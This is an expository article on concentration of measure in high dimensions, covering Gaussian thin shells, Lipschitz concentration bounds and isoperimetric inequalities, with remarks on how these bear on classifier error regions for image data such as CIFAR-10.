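# Concentration of measure in high dimensions: thin shells, the geometry of data and the behaviour of classifiers

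## Points, norms, distributions and classifiers

Concentration of measure is a phenomenon in probability and geometry in which a smooth quantity that depends on many coordinates, such as distance from the centre, is almost the same for every random point in a high-dimensional space. It holds for a large class of distributions. Mathematicians noticed early cases in the 1910s. The phenomenon also arises in statistics and machine learning because their data have many dimensions. A small photograph, written as numbers, is a point with thousands of coordinates, and software that sorts photographs into kinds divides up the space containing those points.

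### An image as a point

A digital image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test set for image-recognition software, consists of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a file layout that puts the 1,024 red values first, row by row from the top, then the 1,024 green values, then the 1,024 blue ones. Each picture is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers in a fixed order, which is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a map. The dimension, d, is the number of coordinates. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image-recognition networks, has d = 150,528.

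The norm of a point x, written ‖x‖, is its distance from the origin. By Pythagoras's theorem, it equals the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The distance between two points is the norm of their difference.

Small changes to many values add up in Euclidean distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 0.01 to all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture brightens it so slightly that hardly anyone would notice, but moves it a distance of 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55. To move the picture equally far, a single value would have to change by 0.55, more than half its range. At d = 150,528, the same brightening moves the picture about 3.9, farther than any change to a single value could.

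*Geometry in Very High Dimensions* (Feres, 2006) uses a puzzle about norms to show that intuition from three dimensions is a poor guide in high dimensions. A cube of side 2, centred at the origin, is divided into 2^d smaller cubes of side 1, each containing a ball of radius 1/2. Another ball, centred at the origin, is just large enough to touch all the others. The centres of the small cubes have coordinates ±1/2 and therefore norm √d/2, so the central ball has radius (√d − 1)/2. This is about 0.21 in the plane. In nine dimensions it is 1, so the ball touches the faces of the large cube, and from ten dimensions on the ball extends beyond them. At d = 3,072 its radius is about 27, although the faces are still at distance 1 from the centre. The ball has room to grow this large because the corners of the cube are at distance √d, about 55, and it does not reach them.

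### Random points

A probability distribution over a space assigns a probability to each region of it. One can treat the photographs a camera might take as draws from a complicated distribution over points with d coordinates, though nobody can write that distribution down.

The mean of a distribution is the average of its draws, coordinate by coordinate. The variance of one coordinate is the average squared deviation from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two coordinates is the average of the product of their deviations. It is positive when the two tend to be high together, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph do, and zero when one tends neither to rise nor to fall as the other rises. The covariance matrix, Σ, is the d by d table of these covariances, with the variances on its diagonal. For CIFAR-10 pictures it has about 9.4 million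 entries. Its trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the diagonal and equals the average squared distance of a random point from the mean.

Two coordinates are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Independent coordinates have zero covariance, but the converse is false. The standard counterexample is a random point on the surface of a sphere. Any two of its coordinates have zero covariance, but the squares of all the coordinates must add up to a fixed total, so all but one of them determine the last one up to its sign.

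Independence matters because the variances of independent quantities add. If d independent coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, their sum has variance d, so it typically lies within a few multiples of √d of zero, and their average has variance 1/d. With 10,000 coordinates, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, because the individual deviations mostly cancel. Much of high-dimensional probability extends this cancellation to quantities more complicated than an average.

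The distribution that lends itself best to exact calculation is the Gaussian, or normal, distribution. In one dimension the standard Gaussian has mean 0, variance 1 and the familiar bell curve, e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), and about 95% of draws fall between −2 and 2. In d dimensions, a standard Gaussian point is simply a list of d independent draws from that curve. Multiplying the d curves together gives the formula for the whole point:

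p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) · e^(−‖x‖²/2)

The formula depends on x only through its norm, so the distribution has no preferred direction. Along any line through the origin, the coordinate of a standard Gaussian point follows the one-dimensional bell curve. Stretching, rotating and shifting the standard Gaussian produces Gaussians with any mean and covariance matrix. In the graduate textbook *High-Dimensional Probability*, Vershynin (2025) writes that the Gaussian is often the easiest high-dimensional distribution to work with. Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, but one can do the calculations for the Gaussian and then ask which results hold for other distributions.

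### Density and mass

The function p above is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume. A region's mass is the probability that a random point falls in it. The mass of a small region is density times volume, and adding the masses of small pieces gives the mass of a larger region.

People often confuse probability density with probability mass, which does little harm in few dimensions. A city's central blocks can have the most residents per square kilometre while most residents live outside the centre, because the rest of the city covers much more ground. In many dimensions, the difference in volume between the centre and the rest becomes extreme. The standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, where it is only about 10^(−1226). Since the total mass is still 1, the distribution must spread over an enormous volume.

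A uniform distribution on a ball shows the effect of volume alone, because each region's share of the mass equals its share of the volume. Scaling a d-dimensional shape by a factor r multiplies its volume by r^d, so in a ball of radius 1, the part within 0.99 of the centre holds 0.99^d of the mass.

| Dimension d | Share of the volume within 99% of the radius |
|---|---|
| 3 | 97% |
| 100 | 37% |
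| 500 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 3,072 | about 4 × 10^(−12) % |

The course chapter *Curses, Blessings, and Surprises in High Dimensions* describes a high-dimensional orange that has almost nothing left to eat once peeled, however thin the peel. The peel can also get thinner as d grows and still contain almost all of the orange. Vershynin asks readers to prove, as an exercise, that an outer layer with a thickness of 5/d times the radius holds over 99% of a ball's volume. At d = 3,072, that thickness is about 0.16% of the radius.

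Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, points out that in high dimensions most of the volume lies near the surface of any shape, round or not, that contains all the smaller copies of itself shrunk towards its centre. The cube is the easiest example. Suppose a point has d independent coordinates, each uniform between 0 and 1. The point lies in the inner cube with 99% of the side length only if every coordinate falls between 0.005 and 0.995. Each coordinate does so with probability 0.99, so all of them do with probability 0.99^d. With thousands of coordinates, at least one almost certainly falls outside that range, which puts the point near the surface.

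Being near the surface does not put the points near one another. They scatter over the whole of it.

The density of a standard Gaussian falls with distance from the origin, while the available volume grows. The balance between these two effects puts nearly all the mass at a distance of about √d, where the density is far lower than at the centre.

### Smooth functions and classifiers

A function f that takes a point and returns a number is 1-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than the distance moved, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ for every pair of points. The norm is 1-Lipschitz, and so is any single coordinate. The average of all d coordinates, which for an image is its overall brightness, changes by at most the distance moved divided by √d. The sum of the coordinates can change by up to √d times the distance moved, so it is not 1-Lipschitz, but the sum divided by √d is. In informal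 discussions of concentration, "smooth" usually means 1-Lipschitz or something close to it.

A classifier is a function that takes a point and returns a label. For CIFAR-10 the label is one of ten, such as airplane, frog or truck. Most classifiers compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. The scores may vary smoothly, but the label changes abruptly, and the points where it changes form the decision boundary. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and compares it with a threshold, so its boundary is flat. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions in d dimensions. The boundary of a neural network can bend in complicated ways.

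The error region of a classifier is the set of inputs that it labels wrongly. The error rate is the probability that a random input falls in this region, so it measures the region's probability mass, but not where the errors are or how far they lie from correctly labelled inputs.

Nobody can compute the error rate exactly for photographs, so researchers estimate it by counting mistakes on images not used in training. CIFAR-10 reserves 10,000 of its 60,000 images for this. An early neural network that Krizhevsky gives as a baseline got 18% of them wrong, or 11% when trained with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Later networks make far fewer mistakes.

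A classifier has to be tested on new pictures because it is easy to fit the old ones in many dimensions. *Curses, Blessings, and Surprises in High Dimensions* illustrates this with five pictures of cars and five of bicycles. One measurement, such as the amount of red, will probably not separate the two groups. With enough measurements, a linear classifier will separate the ten pictures perfectly, but the points will be so sparse that the perfect score is poor evidence of how well it will classify the next picture. In another of the chapter's examples, 100 evenly spaced points cover the interval from 0 to 1 at a spacing of 0.01, but covering a five-dimensional cube as finely takes 10 billion. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality.

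### A short history

High dimensions came up first in physics. A gas of N molecules has 3N velocity components, and if the molecules have equal mass and the total energy is fixed, these components are the coordinates of a point on a sphere in 3N dimensions. The French mathematician Émile Borel worked on this in a 1914 book. Klartag credits the book with the observation that one coordinate of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere very nearly follows a bell curve; two later statisticians had looked for it in Henri Poincaré's writings and not found it. Ledoux, in *The concentration of measure phenomenon*, also traces a geometric version of the law of large numbers to Borel in 1914, in which almost all of a high-dimensional cube lies close, relative to the cube's size, to the flat slice through its centre perpendicular to a main diagonal.

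Paul Lévy, a French probabilist, found the general principle behind such examples. On a sphere of many dimensions, any function that varies slowly is almost constant over almost the whole surface. The date is a little uncertain, since Ledoux puts Lévy's inequality in 1919, while Lehec (2025), in conference slides, dates the underlying theorem about regions on the sphere to around 1950. Lévy did publish a book on functional analysis in 1951, which Milman (1988) cites in *The heritage of P. Lévy in geometrical functional analysis*.

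Little came of Lévy's inequality for decades. Then, around 1970, Vitali Milman used it to give a new proof of a theorem of Aryeh Dvoretzky, which says that every convex body in a high-dimensional space, however angular, has slices that are almost ellipsoids. Milman cut the body at random. The function that describes the body's shape is nearly constant over most of the sphere, so most slices of a suitable dimension are nearly round. Ledoux calls this the "real birth" of the subject. Michel Talagrand, who later did much to extend it, wrote in 1996 that concentration was "arguably one of the great ideas of analysis in our times". By 1974 Christer Borell, and independently Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson, had proved the sharp version of the inequality for Gaussian distributions.

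Statisticians came to concentration of measure through their data. In 2000 David Donoho gave a lecture on high-dimensional data analysis called "The curses and blessings of dimensionality", which Labate (2023), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, still lists as a reference for students. The blessing is that random fluctuations in high dimensions become small and predictable. This material is now standard training for people working on machine learning. Vershynin's textbook for data science applies it to clustering, finding communities in networks and estimating covariance matrices from samples.

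This history raises two questions. The first is exactly when differences between two sets of images that are invisible in any one pixel become decisive across thousands of pixels together. The second is whether an accurate classifier must make mistakes within a short distance of almost every image it labels correctly. A classifier with a small error rate still has an error region, and in a space where measure concentrates, even a region of modest mass can lie close to nearly every point. Theorems answer the second question for spheres and Gaussians, but researchers still disagree about photographs.

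## Why a high-dimensional Gaussian lies on a thin shell

A standard Gaussian point in d dimensions usually lies about √d from the origin. The typical deviation from that distance is about 0.7, whether d is a hundred or a million, and the rule that variances of independent quantities add is almost enough to derive it.

### The squared norm

The squared norm is easier to handle than the norm because it is a plain sum. For a standard Gaussian point X with coordinates X₁, …, X_d,

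‖X‖² = X₁² + X₂² + … + X_d²

Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, so each square averages 1 and the sum averages exactly d.

The variance of one squared coordinate is E[X₁⁴] − (E[X₁²])², where E denotes the mean. For the bell curve, E[X₁⁴] = 3 and E[X₁²] = 1, so this variance is 3 − 1 = 2. The coordinates are independent, so their squares are too, and the variance of the sum is 2d. The sum has a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. For d = 3,072, the squared norm has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of about 78.

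### From the squared norm to the norm

The difference of two squares factors, so ‖X‖² − d = (‖X‖ − √d)(‖X‖ + √d). Dividing gives

‖X‖ − √d = (‖X‖² − d) / (‖X‖ + √d)

The numerator is typically about √(2d) in size, and the denominator is close to 2√d because the norm is close to √d. The quotient is therefore about √(2d)/(2√d) = 1/√2, or 0.71, in size, which does not depend on d.

The cancellation happens because the square root function is nearly flat far from zero. In 10,000 dimensions the squared norm is 10,000 ± 141, so the norm is about 100 ± 0.7.

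Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, turns this estimate into a proof with an identity that simplifies to

‖X‖ − √d = (‖X‖² − d)/(2√d) − (‖X‖ − √d)²/(2√d)

The first term on the right has mean 0 and variance exactly 1/2. The second is a correction that can only lower the norm, so the average norm is slightly less than √d. Replacing the denominator ‖X‖ + √d in the earlier formula with the smaller number √d shows that (‖X‖ − √d)² averages at most 2d/d = 2. So the average norm is within 1/√d of √d, and the variance of the norm is at most 2 in every dimension. The actual variance approaches 1/2 as d grows. The bound is about four times larger because the true denominator is nearly 2√d, and the denominator is squared.

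Wegner also checked this by simulation, drawing 100 random points in each of seven dimensions from 1 to 1,000,000. The average norm was 10.10 at d = 100 and 1,000.03 at d = 1,000,000. The variance stayed between 0.33 and 0.54 throughout, with no upward trend. The exact values for five dimensions are these:

| Dimension d | Radius √d | Standard deviation of ‖X‖² | Standard deviation of ‖X‖ | Standard deviation of ‖X‖ as a share of √d |
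|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 0.70 | 22% |
| 100 | 10 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 7.1% |
| 3,072 | 55.4 | 78.4 | 0.71 | 1.3% |
| 150,528 | 388.0 | 549 | 0.71 | 0.18% |

In one dimension there is no shell, because the norm is the absolute value of a single normal draw and its most likely value is zero. By ten dimensions the standard deviation of the norm has nearly reached its limit.

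### Density times volume

Geometry leads to the same number by another route. The points at distance r from the origin form a sphere whose surface area is proportional to r^(d−1), and the Gaussian density is the same everywhere on it, proportional to e^(−r²/2). A thin layer at radius r therefore holds mass in proportion to

r^(d−1) · e^(−r²/2)

*Curses, Blessings, and Surprises in High Dimensions* derives the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, which is 2π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2), where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. Multiplying this area by the Gaussian's normalizing constant gives the constant factor in the density of the norm. The norm therefore follows the chi distribution, with density r^(d−1) e^(−r²/2) / (2^(d/2−1) Γ(d/2)).

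Up to an additive constant, the logarithm of the norm's density is (d − 1) ln r − r²/2. Its slope is (d − 1)/r − r, which is zero at r = √(d − 1), so the density peaks there, slightly below √d. The second derivative at the peak is −2. The logarithm of a bell curve with variance σ² has second derivative −1/σ², so near its peak the distribution of the norm looks like a bell curve with variance 1/2.

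As the radius grows, the surface area of the sphere increases and the Gaussian density falls. In 3,072 dimensions, their product peaks at a radius of 55.4. Moving out one unit from there multiplies the area by about e^54.9 and divides the density by about e^55.9, so the product falls by a factor of about e, or 2.7. Moving in one unit multiplies the density by about e^54.9 and divides the area by about e^55.9, so the product falls by almost the same factor. The shell is centred where the proportional rates of change of area and density match, and it is thin because the product drops substantially within a unit or two in either direction.

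### How rarely a point strays

Knowing only the variance of a distribution gives weak guarantees about rare events. For any distribution with finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of landing more than k standard deviations from the mean by 1/k². Suppose we draw 60,000 standard Gaussian points in 3,072 dimensions, as many points as CIFAR-10 has pictures, and want a range that contains all their norms with probability 99%. A range is sufficient if each point falls outside it with probability at most one in six million. At that probability, Chebyshev's inequality applied to the squared norm guarantees only that the norms stay below about 440.

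In 2000 Laurent and Massart published a much sharper inequality, which they needed for estimating the sum of squares of an unknown signal from noisy observations. For a standard Gaussian point and any positive number x,

P(‖X‖² ≥ d + 2√(dx) + 2x) ≤ e^(−x)

P(‖X‖² ≤ d − 2√(dx)) ≤ e^(−x)

These bounds imply that all 60,000 norms lie between 51.2 and 59.6 with probability at least 99%. The norm of a single point lies between 53.0 and 57.8 with probability at least 99%.

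The proof uses exponentials in place of squares. Write Z = ‖X‖² − d. For any positive u, Z is at least t exactly when e^(uZ) is at least e^(ut). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level, so

P(Z ≥ t) ≤ e^(−ut) · E[e^(uZ)]

The mean on the right, as a function of u, is the moment-generating function of Z. Because the coordinates are independent, it is a product of d identical factors, one per coordinate. A short integral gives the logarithm of each factor as −u − ½ ln(1 − 2u), for u below 1/2. Laurent and Massart compare power series term by term to show that this is at most u²/(1 − 2u). The probability is therefore at most

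exp(−ut + d·u²/(1 − 2u))

for every u between 0 and 1/2, and one may pick the best. When t = 2√(dx) + 2x, the choice u = √x/(√d + 2√x) makes the exponent exactly −x. For points that fall short of the shell, u is negative and the logarithm of each factor is at most u². The best exponent is then −t²/(4d), which equals −x when t = 2√(dx).

The extra 2x appears only in the upper bound because one very large coordinate can greatly increase the squared norm, while a coordinate equal to zero lowers it by only 1 relative to the average. In the calculation, this asymmetry shows up as the moment-generating function becoming infinite at u = 1/2. Laurent and Massart also prove their lemma for weighted sums of squares, so it applies to Gaussians with unequal variances.

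A bound for the norm follows at once. Since d + 2√(dx) + 2x is at most (√d + √(2x))², setting t = √(2x) gives

P(‖X‖ ≥ √d + t) ≤ e^(−t²/2)

The right-hand side does not depend on the dimension. The norm is the easiest case of a general result: every 1-Lipschitz function of a Gaussian point satisfies the same bound on the probability of exceeding its mean by t.

Many courses on data science teach a simpler result, the Gaussian annulus theorem, which covers both sides of the shell at once. In Wegner's version, for every ε between 0 and √d,

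P(|‖X‖ − √d| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−ε²/16)

With ε = 10, the theorem shows that in any dimension from 100 up, the norm is within 10 of √d with probability above 99%. The bound has the right form, but its constant is poor. For large d, the true probability of a deviation larger than ε falls roughly like e^(−ε²), so the exponent in the bound is too small by a factor of 16. Replacing ‖X‖ + √d by √d, as in the variance bound above, loses a factor of four, and the general-purpose inequality for sums that Wegner applies next loses another factor of four. As a result, the bound is above 1, and therefore useless, until ε passes 4√(ln 2), about 3.3 (the notes mistakenly print 2.8), which is nearly five standard deviations. The standard deviation and the Laurent-Massart bounds describe the actual width of the shell better.

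### Coordinates that are not Gaussian

The bell curve made the calculations exact, but little of the argument depended on it. Vershynin proves a version for any point with independent sub-Gaussian coordinates that satisfy E[X_i²] = 1. The coordinates need not share one distribution. For every t ≥ 0,

P(|‖X‖ − √d| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−c·t²/K⁴)

Here c is a positive constant that does not depend on d or on the distribution, and K measures how heavy the tails of the coordinates are. A random quantity X is sub-Gaussian if its large values are no more common, up to constants, than those of some bell curve. Its sub-Gaussian norm is the smallest t > 0 for which E[e^(X²/t²)] ≤ 2, and K is the largest of these norms among the coordinates. The norm is √(8/3), about 1.63, for a standard normal coordinate and about 1.20 for a fair coin toss with values +1 and −1. Any bounded quantity, such as a pixel value,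 is sub-Gaussian.

The proof begins, as for the Gaussian, with the sum of the terms X_i² − 1. The probability that ‖X‖²/d differs from 1 by at least u is at most 2 exp(−c·d·min(u², u)/K⁴), which is bell-shaped for small u but only exponential for large u. Vershynin then uses the fact that if a non-negative number z differs from 1 by at least δ, then z² differs from 1 by at least the larger of δ and δ². Substituting the larger of δ and δ² for u turns min(u², u) into δ² for every δ. The norm therefore has a bell-shaped tail even though the squared norm has a slower, exponential one, because taking the square root shrinks large deviations.

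The condition E[X_i²] = 1 fixes the radius at √d. The theorem does not require the coordinates to have mean zero.

Because the coordinates are independent, their fluctuations don't reinforce one another. If all d coordinates were copies of one normal draw g, the norm would be √d·|g|, with a spread that grows like √d. Having uncorrelated coordinates is not enough. If a coin toss decides whether a whole Gaussian point is multiplied by 0.50 or 1.32, the coordinates remain uncorrelated with variance 1, but the points lie on two separate shells.

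The sub-Gaussian condition makes large deviations exponentially rare, but a much weaker condition is enough to bound the shell's width. *Thin shell phenomenon* (2025) shows this in worked solutions to exercises from Vershynin's book. If the coordinates are independent with E[X_i²] = 1 and E[X_i⁴] ≤ K⁴, where K is now just a bound on fourth moments, then the norm has variance at most K⁴ and mean between √d − K⁴/√d and √d. The proof divides by ‖X‖ + √d, as in the Gaussian case above.

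Another exercise gives a lower bound. If the variance of each X_i² stays above some fixed α > 0 and the sixth moments stay bounded, then for large d the variance of the norm is at least a constant times α, so the shell's width doesn't shrink to zero. The condition on α is necessary. If each coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, X_i² is always 1 and every point has norm exactly √d. When the coordinates share a distribution, the shell's width for large d is about half the standard deviation of a single squared coordinate, which is 0.71 for normal coordinates and 0.45 for coordinates distributed uniformly over an interval and scaled to variance 1.

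Vershynin leaves the constant c unspecified, so the theorem shows how the probability depends on t and K but doesn't give a numerical range for a given d. The theorem is useful because its assumptions are weak.

### The width does not shrink

The shell is thin relative to its radius. In the table, the ratio of thickness to radius falls from 22% in ten dimensions to 0.18% in 150,528, while the thickness itself stays about the same. A layer extending 2 units to either side of √d holds more than 99% of the mass in both 3,072 and 150,528 dimensions.

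The outer layer of a uniform ball gets thinner as the dimension d grows, but the Gaussian's shell does not. Vershynin sets an exercise to show that a random point in a ball of radius 1 has average norm d/(d + 1). In a ball of radius √d, which matches the Gaussian, the average point therefore lies only about 1/√d below the surface. At d = 3,072 this is 0.018, some 40 times smaller than the Gaussian's 0.71. The ball's mass is concentrated near its edge because the volume is still growing steeply with radius when the density drops to zero. The Gaussian has no edge, so its mass tapers off on both sides of the shell.

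Some authors scale the Gaussian so that each coordinate has variance 1/d instead of 1. The radius is then about 1 and the width about 0.71/√d, which goes to zero as d grows instead of staying near 0.71. The two descriptions differ only in units. For an application, the relevant comparison is between the width and the size of the change being studied, measured in the same units.

### Soap bubbles and spheres

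Writers on machine learning often compare a high-dimensional Gaussian to a soap bubble, a thin film with practically nothing inside. The comparison describes the norm well but is misleading about almost anything one can plot. A scatter plot of any two coordinates of a Gaussian sample, in any dimension, shows a round cloud that is densest in the middle, whereas a photograph of a soap bubble shows a bright rim, because the line of sight passes through more of the film there.

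A formula in Vershynin's book shows how the rim disappears. For a point uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius √d, the density of a single coordinate x is proportional to

(1 − x²/d)^((d−3)/2)

On a circle, where d = 2, the exponent is negative and the coordinate is most likely to be near its extreme values. On an ordinary sphere, where d = 3, the exponent is zero and all values are equally likely. From four dimensions on, the middle is most likely, and for large d the formula approaches the bell curve e^(−x²/2). In these dimensions, the projection of a hollow sphere onto one axis is therefore densest at the centre. The empty interior shows up only in quantities that combine many coordinates, such as the norm.

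The standard Gaussian has no preferred direction, so X/‖X‖ is distributed exactly uniformly on the sphere of radius 1 and is independent of ‖X‖. Programmers use this to generate random points on a sphere. The more obvious method, drawing points in a cube and discarding those outside the ball, fails in high dimensions because it discards nearly every point, as *Curses, Blessings, and Surprises in High Dimensions* shows.

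A Gaussian point is therefore a uniformly random direction multiplied by a random length of about √d. Replacing that length by exactly √d gives a uniform point on the sphere of radius √d, and Vershynin writes informally that the two distributions are roughly the same. He makes one version of this precise by proving that Borel's observation about a single coordinate on the sphere holds along every fixed direction, with the distribution approaching the bell curve equally fast for all of them. The proof writes the coordinate as g·√d/‖X‖, where g is the Gaussian coordinate. With probability approaching 1 as d grows, the norm is within ln d of √d, so the factor √d/‖X‖ is within about (ln d)/√d of 1, and replacing it by 1 barely changes the distribution. The same reasoning works for any fixed number of coordinates, and for rough averages over all of them.

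The uniform distribution on the sphere of radius √d does not approximate the Gaussian well for every event. All points on the sphere have norm √d, but a Gaussian point's norm is within 0.01 of √d only about 1% of the time, and it exceeds √d a little under half the time. Someone who measures the norm precisely can therefore tell the two distributions apart with almost no errors, in any dimension.

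The Gaussian and the sphere also differ in quantities less contrived than an exact norm. One example is the sum of the squares of the first 1,536 coordinates when d = 3,072. For the Gaussian, this sum has mean 1,536 and standard deviation 55. On the sphere the mean is the same, but all 3,072 squares must add up to exactly 3,072, so a high total in one half forces a low total in the other, which reduces the standard deviation to 39. Substituting the sphere for the Gaussian is safe when a question involves only a few coordinates, but it understates how much sums of squares over a large share of them vary.

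## Why smooth functions of many variables are nearly constant

The norm of a Gaussian point has a narrow spread because the norm is 1-Lipschitz, and every other 1-Lipschitz function of the point has a narrow spread too. If X is a standard Gaussian point in any number of dimensions and f is any 1-Lipschitz function, then for every t ≥ 0

P(f(X) − E f(X) ≥ t) ≤ e^(−t²/2)

The function −f is also 1-Lipschitz, so the same bound holds for the probability that f(X) falls at least t below its mean. Adding the two bounds gives the usual two-sided bound, 2e^(−t²/2). Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere and in the Gauss space*, proved that the factor 2 is unnecessary, so f(X) lies within 3.04 of its mean with probability at least 99%. If f can change by up to L times the distance moved, this range becomes 3.04L.

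Because the norm has mean at most √d, applying the inequality to it gives the same bound as the chi-square calculation. That bound is loose for the norm, but the exponent t²/2 is right for a single coordinate, which has variance 1.

The theorem is most useful for functions whose distribution nobody can work out. The distance from X to the nearest of 60,000 fixed points is 1-Lipschitz wherever the points are, so its spread is about 1 or less. The median of the coordinates and the largest absolute value of any coordinate are also 1-Lipschitz. The largest absolute value grows slowly with d (its median is about 3.7 for d = 3,072 and 4.6 for d = 150,528), while its spread shrinks. Concentration limits how much a function varies but does not give the value it varies around.

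### Why the distance between points matters so little

Two independent standard Gaussian points in d dimensions are about √(2d) apart, or 78 when d = 3,072. The values of a 1-Lipschitz function at these points can therefore differ by as much as 78. *Concentration of Gaussian measure* (Tel Aviv University lecture notes, 2005) points out that they differ by less than 6 for 98% of pairs, and examines what keeps the difference so small.

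The gradient of f at a point is the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase, with the slope as its length. For a 1-Lipschitz function that length is at most 1. To change by 78 between X and Y, f would need a gradient pointing along the line from X to Y the whole way. Lines between other pairs of points cross the same places in other directions, most of which are nearly perpendicular to the gradient. A standard Gaussian vector has length about 55, but its component along the gradient averages only √(2/π), or about 0.8, in absolute value.

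To turn this into a proof, one needs the right path from X to Y. The straight line leaves the shell, since its midpoint has norm of only about √(d/2). The notes use an arc instead:

X cos θ + Y sin θ, for θ from 0 to π/2

At each θ, the position on the arc and the velocity, −X sin θ + Y cos θ, are independent standard Gaussian vectors. The rate at which f changes is the component of the velocity along the gradient, multiplied by the gradient's length, so its absolute value averages at most √(2/π), about 0.8. Over the whole arc, f changes on average by at most (π/2) · √(2/π) = √(π/2), about 1.25, in any dimension.

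Running the same argument with exponentials gives a bell-shaped bound, e^(−2t²/π²). Its exponent is about 2.5 times too small, because the arc is π/2 times as long as the radius of the shell. Ledoux gives a short proof with the right exponent. Let f_s(x) be the average of f over Gaussian noise of variance s added to each coordinate of x. Averaging cannot make a function steeper, so f_s is still 1-Lipschitz. For a fixed number u, let φ(s) be the mean of e^(u·f_(1−s)) at a Gaussian point whose coordinates have variance s. At s = 0 the point is the origin and all the noise goes into the averaging, so φ(0) = e^(u·E f(X)). At s = 1 there is no averaging left, so φ(1) = E[e^(u·f(X))]. Differentiating gives

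φ′(s) = (u²/2) · E[‖∇f_(1−s)‖² · e^(u·f_(1−s))] ≤ (u²/2) · φ(s)

where ∇ denotes the gradient. As s goes from 0 to 1, φ therefore grows by a factor of at most e^(u²/2). Markov's inequality then bounds the probability of exceeding the mean by t by e^(−ut + u²/2), and u = t gives e^(−t²/2).

### Enlarging a set

Concentration can also be stated in terms of sets instead of functions. The enlargement A_ε of a set A consists of all points at a distance less than ε from some point of A. The concentration function α(ε) of a distribution is the largest probability that can remain outside A_ε when A has probability at least 1/2. If α(ε) is tiny for a small ε, then nearly all the probability lies within ε of any set that has probability at least 1/2.

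The sphere came first. Lévy's isoperimetric inequality says that among all sets covering half of a sphere, a hemisphere gains the least when enlarged. In the version of Aubrun and colleagues, a set A covering at least half of the sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, with d > 2, satisfies

P(A_ε) ≥ 1 − ½ e^(−dε²/2)

For d = 3,072, a hemisphere enlarged by 0.054, about three degrees of arc, covers more than 99% of the sphere. Almost the whole surface is therefore within about three degrees of any given equator, and also within that distance of the boundary of any region, however irregular, that covers half the sphere.

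Klartag (2026), in *Isoperimetry and Convex Geometry in High Dimensions*, proves a version with unspecified constants by moving into the solid ball. Let B be the part of the sphere at distance ε or more from A. The proof thickens A and B inwards by 1/d to give them volume. Points in one thickened set are still far from points in the other, so the midpoint between a point of each lies at most about 1 − cε² from the centre, for some constant c. A ball of that radius has (1 − cε²)^d times the full volume. By the Brunn-Minkowski inequality, the set of these midpoints has volume at least the square root of the product of the two thickened volumes. Since A is large, B must be exponentially small in d.

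On a sphere of radius √d, all distances are √d times as long and the bound becomes 1 − ½ e^(−ε²/2), with no d in it. As d grows, the first few coordinates of a random point on such a sphere become Gaussian, and caps of the sphere turn into half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. This leads to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality of Sudakov and Tsirelson, and of Borell. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal number is below z. For a set A of probability p,

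P(A_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε)

Equality holds for a half-space. If A is the set where the first coordinate is at most a, then p = Φ(a), and A_ε is the set where the first coordinate is below a + ε. Balls gain the least under ordinary volume, but not under Gaussian measure. In 3,072 dimensions, the ball centred at the origin that holds half the Gaussian mass, enlarged by 3, leaves out about 0.001% of the mass, compared with 0.13% for a half-space that holds half the mass and is enlarged by the same amount.

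The table gives the lowest possible probability of the enlarged set, in any dimension.

| Probability of A | Enlarged by 1 | Enlarged by 2 | Enlarged by 3 | Enlarged by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.87% | 99.99997% |
| 10% | 38.9% | 76.4% | 95.7% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 37.2% | 75.0% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 13.8% | 46.4% | 97.2% |

Typical points in 3,072 dimensions are 55 from the origin and 78 from one another, yet at least 99.87% of points lie within 3 of any given set of probability 1/2. A step of length 3 spread evenly over the coordinates changes each one by 0.054, about a twentieth of its standard deviation, and in 150,528 dimensions by 0.008. Even a set of probability 1%, which might be the error region of a fairly accurate classifier, lies within 5 of at least 99.6% of all points.

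### From sets to functions and back

The two forms of concentration are equivalent, and the proof works for any distribution in any space that has a distance. Take a 1-Lipschitz function f with median M, and let A be the set where f ≤ M, which has probability at least 1/2. If f(x) ≥ M + ε, then x is at least ε away from every point of A, because f cannot climb by ε over a shorter distance. So x lies outside A_ε, and

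P(f(X) ≥ M + ε) ≤ α(ε)

For the converse, take any set A of probability at least 1/2 and let f(x) be the distance from x to A. This function is 1-Lipschitz. It is zero on A and never negative, so 0 is a median. The points where f ≥ ε are the points outside A_ε, so any bound on the probability that a 1-Lipschitz function exceeds its median by at least ε also bounds α(ε).

The argument uses the median and the Gaussian theorem above uses the mean, but this makes little difference. For a 1-Lipschitz function of a standard Gaussian, the two differ by at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

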